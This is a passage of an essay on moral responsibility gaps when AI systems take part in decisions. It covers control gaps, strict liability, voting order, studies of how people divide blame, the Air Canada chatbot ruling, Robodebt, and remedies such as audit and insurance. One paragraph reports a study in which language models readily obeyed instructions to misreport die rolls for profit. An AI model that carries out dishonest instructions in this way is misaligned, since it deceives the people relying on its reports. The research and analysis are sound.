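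A critic can reject the first step of the argument. People often feel that a death calls for blame even when they can find nobody who deserves it, and the word "gap" may only describe that feeling. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people usually feel this way because they either miss that the harm was an accident, for which nobody deserves blame however terrible it was, or overlook someone who is indirectly to blame. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have chosen not to drive. Designers, managers and regulators can likewise be to blame for the conditions under which a machine or an employee later goes wrong.

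They propose looking for control gaps instead. An agent has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the control it morally ought to have, or at least to imitate. The gap exists as soon as the agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk, even if no accident has happened. The panel's adviser already had a control gap on the day it began judging timber roofs, months before the snow.

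Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close such a gap, which the panel could apply as follows:

- Make the artificial agent a moral agent, which no one yet knows how to do for the adviser.
- Give people meaningful control, so that an engineer understands the adviser's reports and can correct them.
- Build in safety barriers, such as software that refuses to assess a type of roof missing from its tests.
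- Restrict where the agent operates, for instance by allowing it to assess only single-storey buildings.

This diagnosis is more useful for prevention because the panel can act on it without first deciding whom to blame. But it has two weaknesses. First, someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Second, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks trace an artificial agent's control gap to a failure by the people who built or supervised it, but the risk can be too high without anyone being at fault, as when a vendor misses a defect that no reasonable test would have found.

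According to its abstract, *AI and Responsibility* (2025) grants that AI raises a serious challenge but holds that it brings an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. That may well describe the collapsed roof better, since many people could have acted differently.

### List's proposal and a critic's reply

List's argument starts with companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. For such cases, List proposes holding the company itself responsible, and letting powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they meet his conditions of moral judgment, information and control.

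List proposes a similar rule for AI. Regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are themselves fit to bear responsibility, or if legal representatives take full responsibility for what the systems do. Either arrangement might need to be backed by assets or insurance so that victims can collect. Where moral AI isn't realistic, List suggests strict liability, which makes an owner or operator pay for harm even without fault. He wants to stop organisations from handing risky decisions to a system and then excusing themselves by saying "the algorithm did it".

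List thinks people can still be responsible for a system's acts if they operated it knowingly and willingly, authorised its use, or designed it. He compares designers to parents, who help make their children who they are but don't normally answer for what the children do as adults. The comparison suits a system that has changed a great deal since its release, but it suits the panel's adviser less well because the vendor can still inspect, update or withdraw the adviser.

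A published comment, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, rejects both of List's conditions. It argues that requiring AI to be a moral agent is too strict, since nobody may be able to build such a system, and that banning anything less would harm patients. Doctors often misdiagnose people or injure them during treatment. A diagnostic system that makes fewer mistakes could save lives without being a moral agent, and regulators could check its performance and take it off the market if it became dangerous.

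List can answer that his rule would permit this system as long as someone accepts liability. The comment's second objection is that this seems unfair, because one person would have to pay for all of the harm when, by assumption, the people involved are not fully responsible for it. Members of a company's board have a special relationship with the company and agreed to take on certain duties, but nobody has that relationship with an AI system. The most plausible scheme would hold a company responsible for its products under existing rules for companies. Liability would then rest on group responsibility, and AI would need no special rule.

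That is a good objection to the idea that liability can fill a gap in blame, but a weaker one to making organisations pay. A hospital that chose to use a system, benefits from it and can insure against its mistakes may be the fairest party to bear the bill, even if it did nothing wrong. The comment itself proposes no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make the different criticism that a legal representative can settle who is responsible, but her signature doesn't give anyone more control over the system.

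### How the order of votes changes who could have stopped a harm

Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) use a precise version, which they call counterfactual responsibility. An agent is responsible for a harm if, at some point before it happened, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

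The licensing panel shows how much the order of decisions matters. Suppose the members vote aloud in turn, so each hears the earlier votes. A, B and C vote to license an unsafe clinic, while D and E vote against, so the licence passes 3 to 2.

| Order of voting | Who could have guaranteed that the licence failed? |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Nobody |
| A, B, D, E, C | C |
| A, D, E, B, C | B and C |
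| D, E, A, B, C | A, B and C |
| All at once, by secret ballot | Nobody |

In the first row, C votes after two votes in favour. If she voted no, D or E could still pass the licence, so she can't guarantee that it fails. In the second row, she votes last with the count at 2 to 2, so the licence would fail if she voted no. With this 3 to 2 result, a member who voted yes is responsible only if everyone after her also voted yes. If four or five members vote yes, nobody is responsible in any order, because at least three votes in favour would remain if one of them voted no.

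It would be odd to excuse five people because they all made the same mistake. Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge this problem with an example in which three people vote secretly and unanimously to kill a cat. Most people would hold all three responsible. Under another definition they are, because each failed to do the best she could to save the cat. Under a further definition, the person responsible is whoever removes the last chance of avoiding harm. In the first row of the table, that is C, whose vote gave the licence its majority.

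The voting order matters more if an AI system has a counted vote. If the system takes C's place in the second row, it alone could have stopped the licence. It then meets the definition, although that doesn't make it a fit target for blame. If the system votes first, a person is more likely to cast the decisive vote.

Mohsen and Naumov propose designing decision procedures so that at least a chosen number of agents are responsible for every harm. If two officers must approve each licence in turn and either can refuse, each can prevent an unsafe licence, so both are responsible for any that gets through. They prove that if some way of dividing up the decisions guarantees k responsible agents, a division among only k agents can too. An organisation therefore doesn't need many reviewers to ensure that two people could have stopped each harm.

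The two-officer rule protects against wrongly approving a clinic, but not against wrongly refusing one. If the first officer refuses a safe clinic, the second can't overturn the refusal, and the first could not have guaranteed approval either. The definition also covers control but not knowledge. An officer who could have refused but had no way to learn about the rotten beam counts as responsible, although few people would blame her.

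### How people actually divide blame

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) tested whether people blame machines, using descriptions of bail decisions in two experiments with 200 people each. Participants saw AI systems and humans as causes of the outcome to a similar degree, and blamed them similarly for the same task. They expected both to justify their decisions, but assigned humans more forward-looking responsibility, such as a duty to see that things go well.

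When a person and a machine share a task, the person may get more of the blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) described to participants fatal accidents in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. If only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both did, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. A panel member who fails to catch an AI adviser's error is in a similar position, so the public may blame her and pay too little attention to the adviser.

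People give an AI system a share of responsibility even when they call it a tool. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked participants about drivers with various kinds of assistant. Participants insisted that the AI assistants were only tools, yet held them partly responsible for what the drivers achieved or got wrong. They didn't hold a simple instrument without AI responsible in this way. All three studies used imagined cases, so they show what people say about blame and not who deserves it. They are a reason to establish who knew what before the public decides whom to blame.

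Delegation can also change how people behave before anything goes wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025), participants' pay depended on the die rolls they reported, which gave them a reason to lie. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than one in five were honest when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting only a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. They cheated less when they had to give the machine explicit rules.

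The researchers also found that language models were far more likely than human agents to obey fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The models are several generations old, and misreporting a die roll is a minor offence, so results might differ for newer systems and serious decisions.

A company could do something similar by telling an agent to "keep costs down" without asking how. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that executives who do this to escape blame are indirectly to blame. That is convincing as ethics, but the executives' intent is harder to prove, since a vague goal leaves little evidence of what they wanted. Requiring explicit written rules would discourage cheating and give investigators a record to examine.

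### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* (2024), a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. Airline staff later said this was not allowed. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and claimed $880, the difference between the two fares.

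In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot (reasons reproduced in Sookman, 2024).

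The tribunal also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It rejected the idea that customers should check one part of the website against another. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* gives the total award as $812.02, including interest and tribunal fees.

The tribunal reached this result without finding out who had made the mistake. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a law firm, notes that there was apparently no evidence about the chatbot's nature or who had designed it. To get compensation, Moffatt needed only to show that the airline gave misleading information without reasonable care, and that relying on it had caused a loss.

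However, the ruling doesn't make companies liable for every error. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so a company that could prove careful testing and monitoring might have a defence. List's strict liability would remove that defence. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts. The patient under the collapsed roof might find it harder to win than Moffatt did, because courts in many countries are reluctant to make regulators pay for failing to prevent harm caused by others.

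### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, shows that people can lose track of who is responsible for a decision even when the software doesn't use machine learning. To recover excess welfare payments, the government used software that took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the person didn't supply other evidence, the department could treat the difference as unreported income and demand repayment.

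The calculation was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, correctly reports no income and receives benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the software assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. She then appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, examined how the scheme passed through several parts of government. In 2014, lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy advised that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. Another department was developing the scheme, and the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention the need for legislation. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who brought the proposal,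 allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to make the obvious inquiry. Morrison rejected the finding.

Different people within the government met Matthias's two conditions. Some lawyers knew about the legal problem but couldn't stop the scheme, while Cabinet could stop it but didn't have the legal advice. People were still responsible, because several of them could have passed the advice on or asked for it. In 2024 an inquiry for the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The service could not sanction officials who had already left.

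Compensation was handled separately. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The government had agreed to refunds and a further A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The payments helped the victims, but they were funded by taxpayers, including people who had received the false debts, and not by the officials personally who had ignored the warnings.

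Averaging was a fixed rule that any clerk could check by hand, so explaining the software would not have been enough to prevent the harm. According to the abstract of a paper on AI responsibility gaps, which Ethical Psychology reproduces, such gaps can also occur with systems that don't learn. Organisations, laws and social conditions can cause them, as can technology.

### What each remedy can do

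A body that uses AI can combine several remedies. They differ in whether they settle blame, compensate victims or prevent further harm.

| Remedy | Blame | Compensation | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named officer | Only if she had the knowledge and power to act | Rarely | Yes, if she can stop the system |
| Liability of the organisation | Partly, if liability depends on fault | Yes | Yes, if the cost affects those who decide |
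| Insurance | No | Yes, even without fault | Only if safer bodies pay less |
| Audit | Supplies evidence | No | Yes, if someone must act on the findings |
| Right of appeal | Rarely | It can reverse the decision, and sometimes award money | For others only if it leads the body to correct its rule |

Naming an officer gives the public someone to question, but that officer can end up taking the blame for the system's failures. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a position that, as AIhub puts it, absorbs liability when an automated system fails. AIhub adds that people in this position quietly correct many errors before they cause harm, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. The officer should therefore have the power to suspend the system and the right to see its error reports. She also needs to know where staff are using AI, which the chief constable in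 the West Midlands case did not.

Holding the organisation liable is the simplest way to compensate a victim, who doesn't have to work out which of 12 people made the decisive mistake. It deters mistakes less reliably in the public sector, as Robodebt showed, because a ministry can pay damages from the public budget and keep everyone in their jobs, whereas a company's owners lose money when it pays.

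Insurance pays even when nobody is at fault, but it can weaken the incentive to be careful. If 50 licensing bodies each have a 2% chance every year of an accident that costs £1 million, and they share the expected cost equally, each pays £20,000 a year. A body that halves its own risk saves the pool £10,000 a year, but its own payment falls by only £200. Premiums based on each body's safety record would reward that body properly. Insurers would also have to ask which AI system each body uses, because if all 50 rely on the same one, a single fault could produce many claims at once.

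Audit is the only one of these remedies whose main purpose is to find a problem before anyone is hurt. For autonomous systems, List endorses an "ethical black box" that, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would let investigators reconstruct how a system reached a decision. But auditors depend on what the body they are auditing tells them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017, and the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. The Royal Commission later found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice. An auditor of the licensing panel should be able to collect files directly, without relying on the panel's account of them.

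Appeals catch mistakes only in cases that the people affected know about and have the means to contest. Some Australians won Robodebt appeals as early as 2017, because tribunal members recognised that an average didn't prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department didn't challenge those rulings in court, where a judgment would have settled the question for everybody, and it kept averaging other people's income. A body that loses an appeal because of its software should have to check every other case the same fault could have affected.

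An appeal would not have helped the patient. The owner of a rejected clinic receives a letter and has a reason to dispute the decision, but a future patient doesn't know that the panel has wrongly approved the roof of a clinic she will use. If the panel learns about its mistakes mainly from appeals, it will hear about safe clinics it refused but very little about dangerous ones it licensed. So it needs inspectors to visit a random sample of the clinics it has approved, including those where the AI system and all five members agreed.
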